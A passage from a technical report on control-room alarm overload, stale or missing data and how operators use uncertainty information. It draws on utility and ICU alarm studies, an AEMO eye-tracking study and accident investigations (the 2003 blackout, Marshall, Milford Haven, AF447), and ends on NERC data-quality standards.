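| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | Under 1%; over 5% is poor | Over 20% from the top two sources alone |

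The stated average is uncertain, because dividing the total by 181 days gives about 1,520 alarms a day, almost twice as many. The stated figure may exclude messages that a reading had returned to normal, which made up almost half of all alarms. Both averages are far above 300, and even the quietest day, with 170 alarms, exceeded the acceptable level. FirstEnergy concluded that "we are asking Operators to decide which alarms to ignore".

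Over a third of the alarms concerned communications, and FirstEnergy classed about half of those as non-critical. Some of them probably meant that a device had stopped reporting, which an operator needs to know when judging a forecast. The loss of a weather station could therefore appear in a utility's alarm list without the operator noticing it.

Logs can also overstate how many alarms operators see. Hemmati, Custer and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Landscape*, analyzed the log of a distribution control center at OG&E, a utility in Oklahoma. Voltage regulators produced over a million alarms in January 2023, 92.9% of the total, but these turned on and off so quickly that they never appeared on the operators' screens. Counting every entry would have given about fourteen times the number of alarms the operators saw.

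### A month of alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have more detailed alarm counts, although a nurse can often check an alarm by looking at the patient, which a grid operator can't do with a distant line. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. There were 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, which is more than the acceptable load for an entire industrial console.

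Four nurse scientists then judged whether 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms were true. They had more evidence than the nurses on duty, including all seven leads of the electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of the heart. When two of them judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false, but the share varied widely by alarm type.

| Alarm | Number | Share true |
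|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm) | 158 | 68% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (abnormally fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 13% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 12% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (needs no treatment) | 4,361 | 5% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (abnormally slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 3% |

A nurse who knows these figures can learn a lot from the type of alarm, as people in the laboratory did from the colors of a likelihood alarm. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most leads, produced 45% of the alarms in the table. But even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false.

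Many true alarms also needed no action. An implanted device in one patient ended 334 episodes of ventricular tachycardia. Of the other 168 true alarms for that rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the threshold for treatment. Those 12 episodes were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

Ordinary movements such as brushing teeth caused some false alarms. In eight of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, interference had spoiled every ECG lead but one, and the clean lead showed that the alarm was false. The bedside screen displayed only two of the seven leads, often not the clean one, so a nurse would have had to print all seven to find it. An operator has the same problem when readings from a working weather station contradict an alert but aren't on the screen.

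The monitors also produced 538,277 silent messages about noise in their own ECG data. If the noise continues, the monitor sounds an alarm and stops detecting dangerous rhythms. The earlier silent message gives a nurse time to fix the electrode, but it is easy to miss among so many others.

A log from one system can leave out many of the alarms people hear. For *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014) observed a Brazilian coronary unit for 40 hours and counted 426 alarms. Almost half came from pumps, ventilators and other equipment, so the patient monitors' log would not have recorded them.

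### Fewer alarms and missed events

Drew and colleagues describe a patient with a known rhythm disorder whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. The monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, mostly of two kinds. Silencing the alarm for the known disorder and raising the limit to 150 would have removed nearly all of them. With the higher limit, though, the monitor would also have stayed quiet if the patient's heart rate had risen to 145. Drew and colleagues suggested these settings afterwards and did not test them.

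OG&E went further and reviewed all the alarms from its reclosers, which are switches that cut off a faulty section of line and try to restore it. Reclosers could generate about a hundred kinds of alarm, but engineers and senior operators agreed that only nine needed action. The others would move to a second screen, which operators could check when they had time. Hemmati and colleagues applied this rule to the logs from January to May 2023. For one type of recloser, it would have removed at least 97% of alarms from the main screen every month. For the other type, it would have removed 60% in January and 99.4% in May. The May figure is higher because the number of alarms jumped from 2,981 to 184,782 that month, while the number needing action hardly changed.

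These calculations were made from old logs before any operator had used the new screens, so they don't show whether operators would respond faster to the remaining alarms or miss something on the second screen. None of the nine alarms concerns communications, although Hemmati and colleagues say that a lost link often sets off a burst of messages. The new layout would remove that burst from the main screen, and operators would lose a sign that some of the data had become unreliable. A single message such as "12 reclosers not reporting" could preserve that sign.

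It takes much longer to measure missed events than to count alarms. In the San Francisco study, which covered five intensive care units for a month, only six patients had ventricular tachycardia that lasted long enough to treat. If a hospital changed its alarm settings and staff caught the next six such cases, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 39%. A utility testing whether a new alarm screen is safe will have the same difficulty, because serious faults are rare.

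### From alarm counts to people's responses

High alarm counts make alarm fatigue plausible but don't measure it. Drew and colleagues did not record whether nurses answered the alarms or how quickly. Hemmati and colleagues call alarm fatigue a leading contributor to switching incidents in the electricity industry but give no figures for it.

The best-known evidence about how staff respond to alarms comes from individual disasters. In a case the press reported in 2010, a hospital patient died after repeated alarms for a low heart rate, and none of the staff on duty recalled hearing them. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. Operators at an Australian gas plant that exploded in 1998 routinely ignored alarms, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*. They received 300 to 400 a day, only slightly more than the manageable rate in the standard, so an alarm rate near that level isn't necessarily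 safe.

*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of hospital studies, cites an estimate that nurses in intensive care spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms. If most of those alarms are false, much of this time is taken from other care, even if the nurses never miss a true alarm.

The questionnaire that EEMUA 191 recommends for measuring operators' experience is also unreliable. It asks operators to mark each alarm as needing action, needing a check, worth noting, of little use or a nuisance. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) tested it with qualified plant operators during refresher training in a simulator, where everyone in a scenario received the same alarms in the same order. Thirteen operators rated 28 alarms in one scenario, and six rated 23 in the other. Agreement between operators was 0.18 and 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect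 agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The usual minimum for a reliable measure is 0.80.

For one alarm, five operators chose "action", three "check", four "noted" and one "nuisance". They may have understood the categories differently, since the form gives little guidance. Their agreement scores would also be low partly because many alarms got mostly the same rating, which leaves little variation in the data. Still, a utility that asks two operators which alarms are useful may get different answers.

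Safety engineers have to assume how often operators will fail to respond correctly to an alarm. Atkinson notes that they often assume one time in ten, without any real justification. The failure rate could be much higher for an alarm that is true 3% of the time and arrives during a flood of alarms.

### Eye tracking at Australia's energy market operator

*Human-Centred Information Visualisation for Improved Situational Awareness & Critical Decision Making* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) that used eye-tracking glasses to record what its staff looked at during a day of training. The two participants were an operator with about two years' experience and a specialist with five. Each sat at a desk with seven screens and worked through three scenarios of about an hour each: a routine shift, a shortage of reserve power and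 a sudden fault on the network.

During the routine scenario, the specialist spent two and a half minutes investigating an alarm about a tripped line. The specialist used four applications with ten windows and switched between them 14 times, or about once every 11 seconds. In a longer task of six and a half minutes, the specialist used the same four applications and five further windows, and switched 12 times. The other participant handled the same alarm with a different set of windows, keeping several small alarm lists open, while the specialist had one list that filled half a screen.

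Goodwin and colleagues also audited 49 interfaces from the main applications. Most were tables of text and numbers. The designers highlighted data in at least 15 contrasting colors, on five background colors. Operators may therefore have to remember what a color means in each window, although the study did not measure how often they got it wrong.

These results are a good argument against adding a separate panel for model confidence and data availability. An operator who investigates an alert would have to find another window, learn its colors and relate what it shows to the forecast. If the ridge station has failed, a warning about the failure should appear next to the 20% chance of damaging wind, where the operator is already looking.

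Another possible place is the single-line diagram, a schematic map of the whole network that AEMO's operators memorize in training. The specialist looked at it for about six minutes in an hour, in short glances across nearly all of the region. Goodwin and colleagues propose adding information to it, including natural hazards and predicted violations of voltage limits. But the diagram already uses color, size and blinking symbols, so a mark for every stale reading could make it unreadable. Goodwin and colleagues also recommend a way to build standard dashboards quickly, for use until AEMO has a better-integrated system.

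The study had only two participants, and the researchers drew detailed diagrams of switching for only one of them. Fourteen switches aren't necessarily too many. Operators find out that a source is wrong by comparing it with others, and an interface that removed all the switching might remove this checking too. Eye tracking shows that someone looked at a reading, but not whether they understood it or noticed that it was stale.

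It shows even less about weather forecasts, because the training room had no live weather applications and the trainers described the weather before each scenario. The researchers also spent a day in the live control room, where they could take notes but not record. They saw operators gather around one desk during complex events and hand over shifts with spoken summaries and their own notes. Unless someone mentions a failed weather station at the handover, the next operator may not learn about it.

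Staff who manage power shutoffs to prevent fires have a similar problem with scattered information. *The Human Factors of Power Safety Shutoff Decision Making* (US Department of Energy, Office of Electricity, 2021) describes one utility where incident commanders could easily see only some of the risk factors related to current weather. They had to search for the rest in what the department calls a "time-consuming and error-prone scavenger hunt". Researchers redesigned the displays with the commanders, then assessed the new design by asking users and by running computer models of visual clutter and of which items stand out. Those methods can show that a screen is easier to read, but the department reports no test of whether commanders made better decisions with it.

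### Whether operators want uncertainty information

Making uncertainty easier to find helps only if operators use it, and many have said they don't need it. For a study funded by the US Department of Energy in 2012, L. W. Jones and colleagues interviewed 33 transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage grids. Corinna Möhrlen, who manages the forecasting company WEPROG, summarizes the results in an article for ESIG, an association for energy system planners and operators. Only 25% of the operators considered uncertainty information important in the control room, and it came last in their ranking.

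Möhrlen led a second survey about five years later, with 24 responses and 15 interviews, and found that little had changed. The few organizations that used uncertainty forecasts, or were about to, ran island grids, got more than 30% of their power from wind and sun, or had an employee or consultant who had brought in the knowledge. Hydro-Québec and the Portuguese grid company, for example, used uncertainty forecasts to decide how much reserve power to hold.

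This pattern suggests that demand for uncertainty information depends on how much harm a forecast error does. A large grid with many power plants and strong links to its neighbors can make up for a wrong wind forecast, while an island can't import the difference. Many of the companies that saw little use for uncertainty information in 2012 may have been right at the time, but they now have much more wind and solar power to manage.

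Some companies may also feel that they already have information about uncertainty. In Möhrlen's survey, 90% of respondents used several forecasts or forecast providers, and a wide gap between two forecasts is a rough sign of uncertainty. Möhrlen objects that several single forecasts leave out the extremes, which matter most. The wind-power games illustrated how three forecasts can all miss the same shutdown.

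Another reason may be that a range does not specify what action to take. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (PNNL, 2024) reports that US transmission operators must assess the reliability of their grid every 30 minutes, and that engineers and operators see the work differently. An engineer may find a probability distribution informative, but an operator with half an hour until the next assessment and no rule for when a 20% risk justifies action could reasonably see it as extra work.

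But a low rating doesn't show that the information is useless, because people don't always trust the display that helps them most. The interviews were with companies, so the answers may reflect the views of managers rather than operators. Both surveys also predate most of the AI forecasts now in control rooms.

Attitudes to AI may be changing too. In a report on future control rooms, CSIRO (2023), Australia's national science agency, found few uses of machine learning in grid operations anywhere. It attributed this mainly to concerns about trust, a lack of demonstrated value and a preference for existing systems. Two years later, Great Britain's system operator was running an AI solar forecast in its control room. In a workshop with Goodwin and colleagues, ten control-room staff and managers at AEMO asked for AI help with handovers, alarm filtering and finding the right procedure, and wanted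 people to make the final decisions. One of AEMO's procedures is about 170 pages long, which may explain why they wanted help with searching.

### A British prototype for a new kind of alarm

Some utilities already send their operators alarms about model confidence and predicted trouble. *Network Event & Alarm Transparency (NEAT)* (Begg, 2023) describes two automatic systems on the distribution network in southwest England. One manages the output of generators in Cornwall, and the other adjusts voltages in Devon and Somerset. The voltage system estimates conditions where it has no sensor readings, and an alarm goes off if it can't do this with enough confidence. Other alarms warn of overloads that are happening now or expected soon. When such problems arise, the systems may fall back to a safe setting, which can mean cutting a generator's output.

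Staff found it hard to work out afterwards what had caused these alarms. The network company therefore built a prototype dashboard that combined them with ordinary alarms, measurements and weather data, and tried it from November 2022 to February 2023. It identified 37 events, nearly 75% of them at three sites. Users found the dashboard easy to navigate but couldn't make sense of switching operations without a network diagram, which was in a different system.

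The trial was a weak test. The company had switched off the voltage system before the trial began, so users saw old voltage data. Somebody has to be responsible for noticing when an estimate loses confidence because a link is down, but nobody at the company had that job. The dashboard was designed for that role, so support staff and designers of similar systems reviewed it instead. The project closed in 2023 without putting the dashboard into routine use, and Begg recommended another trial in an area with more communication failures.

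### Combining observation with experiments

Observation revealed problems that an experimenter would probably not have thought to include, such as heart alarms set off by toothbrushing or a dashboard that nobody used. It also shows how often events occur in practice. Experimenters set that frequency themselves, for example by making 30% of containers bad, so only a log can establish that a real operator's desk is in an alarm flood a quarter of the time.

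Observation is much weaker than experiment at identifying causes. Suppose a log shows that operators miss more alarms in hours with many alarms. Those are also the hours with storms, ringing phones and damaged equipment, so the number of alarms may not be the cause. An experimenter can change the number of alarms and keep everything else the same, which is how the laboratory studies could attribute the cry-wolf effect to false alarms.

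Researchers could do both in training rooms. AEMO's training room has the same desks and most of the same software as the live room, and Atkinson recruited working operators through training they had to attend anyway. A utility could replay a real storm from its logs, freeze the reading from one weather station, and show only half of the operators a message that the station has failed. The recordings would show who noticed the frozen reading, how long it took them and whether it changed their decision about the line.

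## Accident investigations

In a few accidents where operators received faulty data, official investigators worked out minute by minute what information the operators had. Utilities can test in training whether staff notice a frozen reading, but the accident reports are the best record of how people act on faulty alarms when a mistake can ruin a river or kill passengers. The reports cover only cases that ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same displays work.

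### The 2003 blackout: an alarm system that stopped without warning

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. It began on the Ohio network of the utility FirstEnergy, where the control room's alarm software stopped working at 14:14. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, said in its final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), that the computer support staff did not know about the failure for at least 40 minutes and that nobody told the operators.

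The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the alarm fault as one error in a program compiled from four million lines of code. Two processes altered the same data at the same moment, and the alarm program went into an endless loop. When the main server failed at 14:41, a backup took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Support staff restarted the servers at 15:08, but the alarms still did not work, and the staff did not check with the operators that they did.

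Measurements still appeared on the screens, but the operators relied on alarms to alert them to changes. At 15:05 a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and switched off. NERC found that working displays showed the loss, but the operators didn't notice it. They lost a second line at 15:32 and a third at 15:41. According to ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid*, they realized what was happening at 15:41, when the control room lights flickered. The blackout spread across the Northeast about half an hour later.

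The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the two governments' inquiry, shows when the lack of alarms became dangerous. The inquiry's engineers reconstructed the state of the grid at 15:05 and tested more than 800 possible failures. None would have pushed a line or voltage past its limit before the first line was lost, but two would have immediately overloaded several lines afterward. The grid was therefore within its limits for the first 51 minutes without alarms. Once the line was lost, the rules required operators to make the grid secure again within 30 minutes, but they didn't know that this period had begun.

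A neighboring utility called FirstEnergy at 14:32 to report that one of FirstEnergy's lines had tripped and come back into service. The report was correct, but the operator's alarm system had failed. Because he had no alarm for the line, he dismissed the call as wrong or irrelevant.

In the earlier calculation for the first ridge line, an event occurs in 2% of forecast periods. If the detector is working and issues no alert, the chance of an event falls to 0.2%. If the detector has stopped, the chance is still 2%, nearly ten times higher. An operator who doesn't know the detector has stopped will wrongly use the 0.2% figure.

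*Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the task force's interim report, lists among the causes FirstEnergy's lack of procedures to keep its operators continually aware of whether their critical monitoring tools were working. One simple check is to time the gap since the last alarm. In the alarm log that FirstEnergy later studied, the quietest day had 170 alarms at one desk, or about one every eight and a half minutes. At that rate, the 87 minutes between 14:14 and 15:41 would have produced about ten. Software that timed the gap could have prompted someone to check well before the lights flickered. A regular test signal would be more reliable, because real alarms come in bursts and a long gap can occur by chance.

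### A grid model without the status of one line

FirstEnergy's operators had a backup in the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region. MISO ran a state estimator and used its results in a contingency analysis to check whether the grid could withstand another failure. NERC lists the estimator as ineffective from 12:15 to 16:04.

If a state estimator's model includes a switched-off line as carrying power, the measured flows elsewhere don't fit the model, and the calculation can't reach an acceptable solution. This happened at 12:15 because the software had no automatic link to the status of a line in Indiana. An analyst corrected the status by hand and got a good solution at about 13:00. He had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes to do this, and he forgot to turn it back on.

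Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator still failed to solve. By then a brush fire had put another line out of service in southwestern Ohio, and MISO's software wasn't linked to that line's status either. An engineer suspected the line was out, but an operator mistakenly told him it was in service. The engineer kept trying until about 15:29, when the operator telephoned the neighboring organization responsible for the line and learned that it was out. The contingency analysis solved at 15:41, and the software was running automatically again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

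This failure was less misleading than FirstEnergy's because a model that can't solve doesn't produce a false picture. MISO's staff knew for much of the afternoon that something was wrong, but they took far too long to find the missing fact. A message such as "no solution: measured flows conflict with the assumed status of this line" might have shortened the search. It would not have prevented the lapse between 13:00 and 14:40, when the last result was getting older. To prevent that, the display needed to show the result's age.

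### How operators checked data by telephone

The phone call that settled the line's status was one of many that day. *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations* (Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues, 2007), a study for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, examined 619 pages of telephone transcripts. The calls ran from 10:00 to 17:18 and involved more than 400 speakers from over 50 organizations.

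Many of the callers' questions were predictable, such as whether a line was out, why it had tripped and how heavily it was loaded. In most cases the information was available on displays or from other data sources. Guttromson and colleagues interviewed eight experts on the blackout to work out why operators phoned anyway. The experts mentioned human error, late or incomplete data, and the difference between measured and estimated values.

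These doubts are all about data availability. An operator who sees 800 megawatts on a screen may not know whether a meter measured it ten seconds ago or a model estimated it from other readings, but a colleague beside the equipment may. Marking estimated and old values would remove the need for some of these calls. Guttromson and colleagues mention showing confidence levels for specific data as one way to improve displays, but they did not test it.

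Operators made other calls to find out what their neighbors had decided, what they were about to do and when. A display of line flows can't show that the next control room plans to shut down a generator in ten minutes. Calls were also slow. Nearly a third of the exchanges were greetings or checks that the caller had reached the right person. A control room that relies on the telephone to verify its data will have the least time for calls when it has the most data to check.

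The researchers analyzed only nine conversations in detail, choosing ones that represented frequent activities. The analysis is good evidence of why operators call each other, but not of how often a call corrects a mistake.

### Marshall, Michigan, 2010: a leak alarm explained away

The alarms worked when an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pipeline's owner, Enbridge, took more than 17 hours to discover the rupture. During that time, staff in the control room in Edmonton, Canada, restarted the pumps twice. These restarts accounted for 81% of the 843,000 gallons that escaped.

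Enbridge's leak detector was a model that calculated the expected flow and pressure in each section of pipe, compared them with the meter readings, and raised an alarm if too much oil was unaccounted for. The model assumed the pipe was full of liquid. If the pressure drops too low, some of the oil turns to vapor and forms a pocket, which is called column separation. Oil pumped in then fills the pocket instead of coming out at the far end, so the detector can raise an alarm even though nothing has leaked.

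| Time | What the control room saw | What the staff concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 5:58 p.m. | Three alarms at the Marshall pumping station, including low pressure | Effects of a planned shutdown |
| 6:03 p.m. | A severe leak alarm, which soon cleared; pressure stayed at zero | Column separation |
| Monday, 4:04–5:03 a.m., first restart | Repeated leak alarms; pressure after Marshall never above 3 psi | The pipe was still filling |
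| 7:20–7:52 a.m., second restart | More leak alarms; pressure never above 4 psi | Column separation again |
| 10:16 a.m. | No calls from the public | Probably a computer or instrument fault |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker phoned about oil in a creek | A rupture |

The pipe had a tear over six feet long the whole time. The first leak alarm cleared because the planned shutdown had stopped the flow, so the detector had no imbalance to measure. Two operators told investigators they stopped worrying about the low pressure once the alarm cleared. The incoming shift lead and operator said nobody had told them about it. Enbridge required a spoken handover but no written record.

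After the first restart, a shift lead asked whether the alarm was valid. The analyst responsible for the leak detector replied that it was "false", because the software was unreliable during column separation. That unreliability made the alarm weak evidence of a leak, but it didn't show that there was no leak. In the mock shutoff experiments, a caption saying that forecasters had low confidence similarly made people less willing to act on a strong warning.

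The second mistake was circular reasoning. The analyst dismissed the alarm because the software indicated column separation, but a ruptured pipe also loses oil and leaves a void, which would produce the same indication. The staff had other evidence that could distinguish a rupture from column separation. The land around Marshall was too flat for column separation to be likely. Operators were also pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had arrived at the far end after roughly an hour.

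How strongly the staff should have suspected a rupture depends on how likely one was to begin with. Suppose that only one such alarm in 1,000 means a rupture. If ordinary column separation outlasts the expected refilling time in one case in 50, and a rupture always does, the odds of a rupture rise to about 1 to 20 once that time has passed. If rupture alarms are also ten times as likely as separation alarms to come from ground that flat, the odds rise to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reasonable first estimate can become badly wrong within an hour.

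Some of the staff had doubts. During the first restart, the night-shift operator said that either the line had drained or it was leaking. After the second, he said, "Something about this feels wrong". The display did not help him weigh the two explanations. The leak detector's 5-minute, 20-minute and 2-hour alarms indicated the size of a possible leak but not its probability or the evidence behind it. One operator and one shift lead said they did not know how to use the detector's more detailed screens. The simulator on which operators practiced leaks had no leak-detector alarms.

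The detector also had faulty inputs. Workers had closed the valves at one upstream station, so its pressure gauges no longer measured the pressure in the pipeline. The software kept using their readings until the analyst overrode them at about the end of the first restart. The NTSB found that the mismatch produced extra signs of column separation and made the alarms less credible. Another gauge, downstream of Marshall, had been excluded from the calculation for three days when the pipe burst, but the detector still raised the leak alarm.

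At 10:16 a.m. a shift lead asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought not, partly because nobody had phoned to report a leak. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but the dispatchers did not contact Enbridge. The lack of calls meant that information was not reaching Enbridge, as the lack of alarms had at FirstEnergy.

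Enbridge required operators to shut down a line if they couldn't explain an abnormality within ten minutes. The company adopted the rule after a 1991 spill in Minnesota, when staff in the same control center blamed column separation and faulty instruments while a burst pipe released 1.7 million gallons. By 2010, staff had become used to exceeding the limit, and on the night of that year's spill a shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. A better display might have made the rule easier to follow, but the NTSB also blamed poor training, weak teamwork and a culture that tolerated violations.

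### Milford Haven, 1994: too many true alarms

On the morning of July 24, 1994, a lightning storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and operators struggled for hours to keep one of them running. A valve at the outlet of a vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open, and operators kept pumping liquid into the vessel. The excess eventually reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and overfilled a drum. A pipe broke, about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

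In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The usual industry targets assume that an operator needs ten minutes to deal with each alarm. At that rate, the 275 alarms would have taken about 46 hours of work. The signals the operators missed included an alarm for the high liquid level in the flare drum.

This could happen without most of the alarms being false, because the plant was in real trouble and one fault set off alarms in many places. The alarm load therefore explains more here than the cry-wolf effect. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, also notes that the screens gave no overview of the process. An overview comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it could have exposed the shut valve, even though the valve's own symbol was wrong.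 At Marshall, the same comparison showed that most of the oil was missing.

Removing alarms would have only partly helped, because the operators also needed a reason to doubt the valve symbol. Besides the display, HSE criticizes the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed.

### Air France 447, 2009: a warning that stopped when the data became invalid

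On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The accident is a clear example of an alarm that depended on its data being valid. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but this crew mostly kept it raised.

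The stall warning used sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Those sensors are unreliable at very low speed, so the aircraft's computers rejected their readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. During the fall, the measured speed dropped below that limit and the warning stopped, although the stall had deepened.

When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the angle readings became valid again, and the warning came back. Lowering the nose was correct, but it seemed to set off the warning, and pulling the nose up again could silence it. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have learned to pull the nose up.

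The recordings don't show how much this reversal influenced the crew. The crew never said the aircraft had stalled, and they hadn't responded correctly during the first 54 seconds, when the warning was working as intended. The BEA nevertheless recommended a review of how the stall warning operates when measured speeds are very low.

The ridge line could have the same fault. Suppose software sends an alert when a gauge measures a gust above 45 mph, but a quality filter rejects any reading above 90 mph as implausible. The alert would disappear when a gust exceeded 90 mph and return as the wind eased. The filter is sensible because broken gauges do produce absurd readings, but the software should not treat a rejected reading as a normal one. The display needs a third state besides "alert" and "no alert", such as "wind unknown: reading rejected", and the operator needs to see the last accepted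 reading.

Enbridge's leak detector kept using gauges that no longer measured the pipeline, which made a true alarm look doubtful. The Airbus instead discarded doubtful readings, which silenced a true alarm. A stricter or looser rule for accepting data would only replace one problem with the other, unless the display also showed that the data was in doubt.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

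The official report on the blackout of April 28, 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, is less informative about displays. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, published the final report by a panel of 49 experts the following March. The summary attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected, and names no failed alarm or misleading screen.

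One finding does concern missing data. According to Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula*, the report lists poor visibility of distributed generation, meaning small plants such as rooftop solar panels, among the root causes. Great Britain has a similar gap, with small generators that send no readings to the system operator. A display can flag a weather station that stops reporting, but it can flag a source that was never connected only if someone has listed that source as missing.

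In Ohio, operators had about an hour between the first line failure and the cascade, so a working alarm could have changed what they did. In Spain, the cascade took only about 90 seconds, and hardly anyone could have read a new alarm, understood it and acted before the grid collapsed. A display could have helped only before the cascade, by showing that the system was becoming vulnerable. Forecast alerts are meant to give this warning, but the Spanish blackout provides no evidence on whether one would have worked.

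### Hindsight

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the important signals easy to pick out. At Marshall, zero pressure and missing oil look like obvious signs of a rupture, but to the staff they were also signs of column separation, which they had dealt with before. The NTSB calls it "natural" that they assumed column separation, because ruptures were rare and the leak alarm often sounded during startups and shutdowns.

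Investigators also have far more time than operators. The task force spent thousands of hours matching its model of the 2003 grid to recorded conditions at more than 1,500 locations. MISO's staff were trying to get a solution from their own model on the afternoon of the blackout, without the status of one line. Investigators can therefore establish the state of the grid at 15:05 without showing that anyone could have known it a minute later.

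Guttromson and colleagues recommend asking why the situation made sense to operators at the time. The answer helps display designers more than a list of what the operators should have noticed. A louder alarm may help an operator who overlooks a signal, but the Marshall staff saw their alarms and had an explanation for them. They would probably have explained a louder alarm the same way.

What counts as a cause also depends on the investigator's purpose. NERC rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause of the 2003 blackout and looks for the decisions by people and organizations that led to the failure. That makes sense because NERC wants companies to change their practices. A display designer learns more from the mechanical account, in which a program stalled while the screen looked normal.

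An accident report cannot easily show that a better display would have prevented the accident. When FirstEnergy's first line failed, the Cleveland and Akron area had no significant spare generation ready to use. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also found that the area had no plan for the sudden loss of a critical nuclear plant there. Even if operators had known everything at 15:05, they would have had few good options and little time.

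### The times the same display worked

Accident reports also exclude cases where nothing went wrong. Suppose nine in ten control rooms use a certain kind of alarm list, and nine in ten accidents happen in rooms that use it. The list will appear in most reports, even though rooms that use it have the same accident rate as rooms that don't. To find out whether the list is dangerous, researchers would also have to count the rooms and shifts without accidents.

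In 2010, the year of the Marshall rupture, Enbridge's leak analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls per 12-hour shift about the detector's alarms. Over a year that would be roughly 1,200 to 3,100 calls, almost none of them about a rupture, so blaming column separation or an instrument must usually have been right. But the average for the whole network was a poor guide to the pipeline that ruptured. Since July 2009 that pipeline had produced only three leak alarms that staff attributed to column separation, none of them near Marshall. A display that showed this record beside the alarm would have given staff a reason to take the alarm more seriously.

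The BEA also examined 13 earlier events in which similar Airbus aircraft had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The stall warning sounded in nine of them, and all the crews kept control, so neither unreliable speed readings nor a brief stall warning is enough to explain the crash. The comparison can't show how dangerous the 60-knot rule was, because none of the other crews entered a stall deep enough to encounter it.

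One accident proves that a type of failure is possible, which is enough evidence for some design decisions. A utility can add a test signal without knowing how often its alarm software stalls, because the signal costs little. But hiding hundreds of low-priority alarms could either prevent another accident like the one at Milford Haven or conceal the one reading that would have exposed a faulty valve. Only records from ordinary shifts can show which is more likely.

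## Rules and design guidelines, and the evidence behind them

The 2003 blackout eventually led to two North American standards that require grid companies to show operators the quality of their live data and warn them when the alarm software fails. Pipelines and nuclear plants have their own rules and guidelines, and government agencies and researchers have started to publish advice on AI in control rooms. Most of these documents deal with live measurements, and few cover the data used to make a forecast.

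### What the grid standards require

TOP-010-1(i) applies to transmission operators, which run high-voltage lines, and to balancing authorities, which keep generation equal to demand. IRO-018-1(i) applies to reliability coordinators, which oversee a whole region, as MISO did in 2003. The requirements are almost the same.

| What the company must have | TOP-010-1(i) | IRO-018-1(i) |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure for the quality of real-time data | R1 for transmission operators, R2 for balancing authorities | R1 |
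| A procedure for the quality of the analysis built on that data | R3, transmission operators only | R2 |
| A monitor that tells operators when the alarm processor fails | R4, both | R3 |

The data procedure consists of criteria for judging the data, a way to show its quality to the operator, and steps to take with the supplier when bad data affects the analysis. When NERC (2016) asked for approval of the standards, it gave examples of what the criteria might catch, including readings outside a set range, readings not updated within a set time, and values typed in manually over the measured ones. The check on update times would catch many stale values, and the check for manual entries would catch some substituted ones. A frozen gauge that keeps sending the same plausible number with a new timestamp could pass all three checks.

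NERC suggests indicators such as color codes or data quality flags (for example, a letter beside the number), and accepts others. Each company chooses its own indicator and sets its own criteria, so one control room could mark a reading as stale after 30 seconds and a neighboring one after ten minutes.

A draft of the standards required companies to "resolve" data problems. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016) records that the drafters changed this to "address", and the petition explains that a company may be unable to fix data from somebody else's equipment. It can notify the supplier, switch to another source or enter a value by hand, though a hand-entered value also needs a flag and soon goes out of date.

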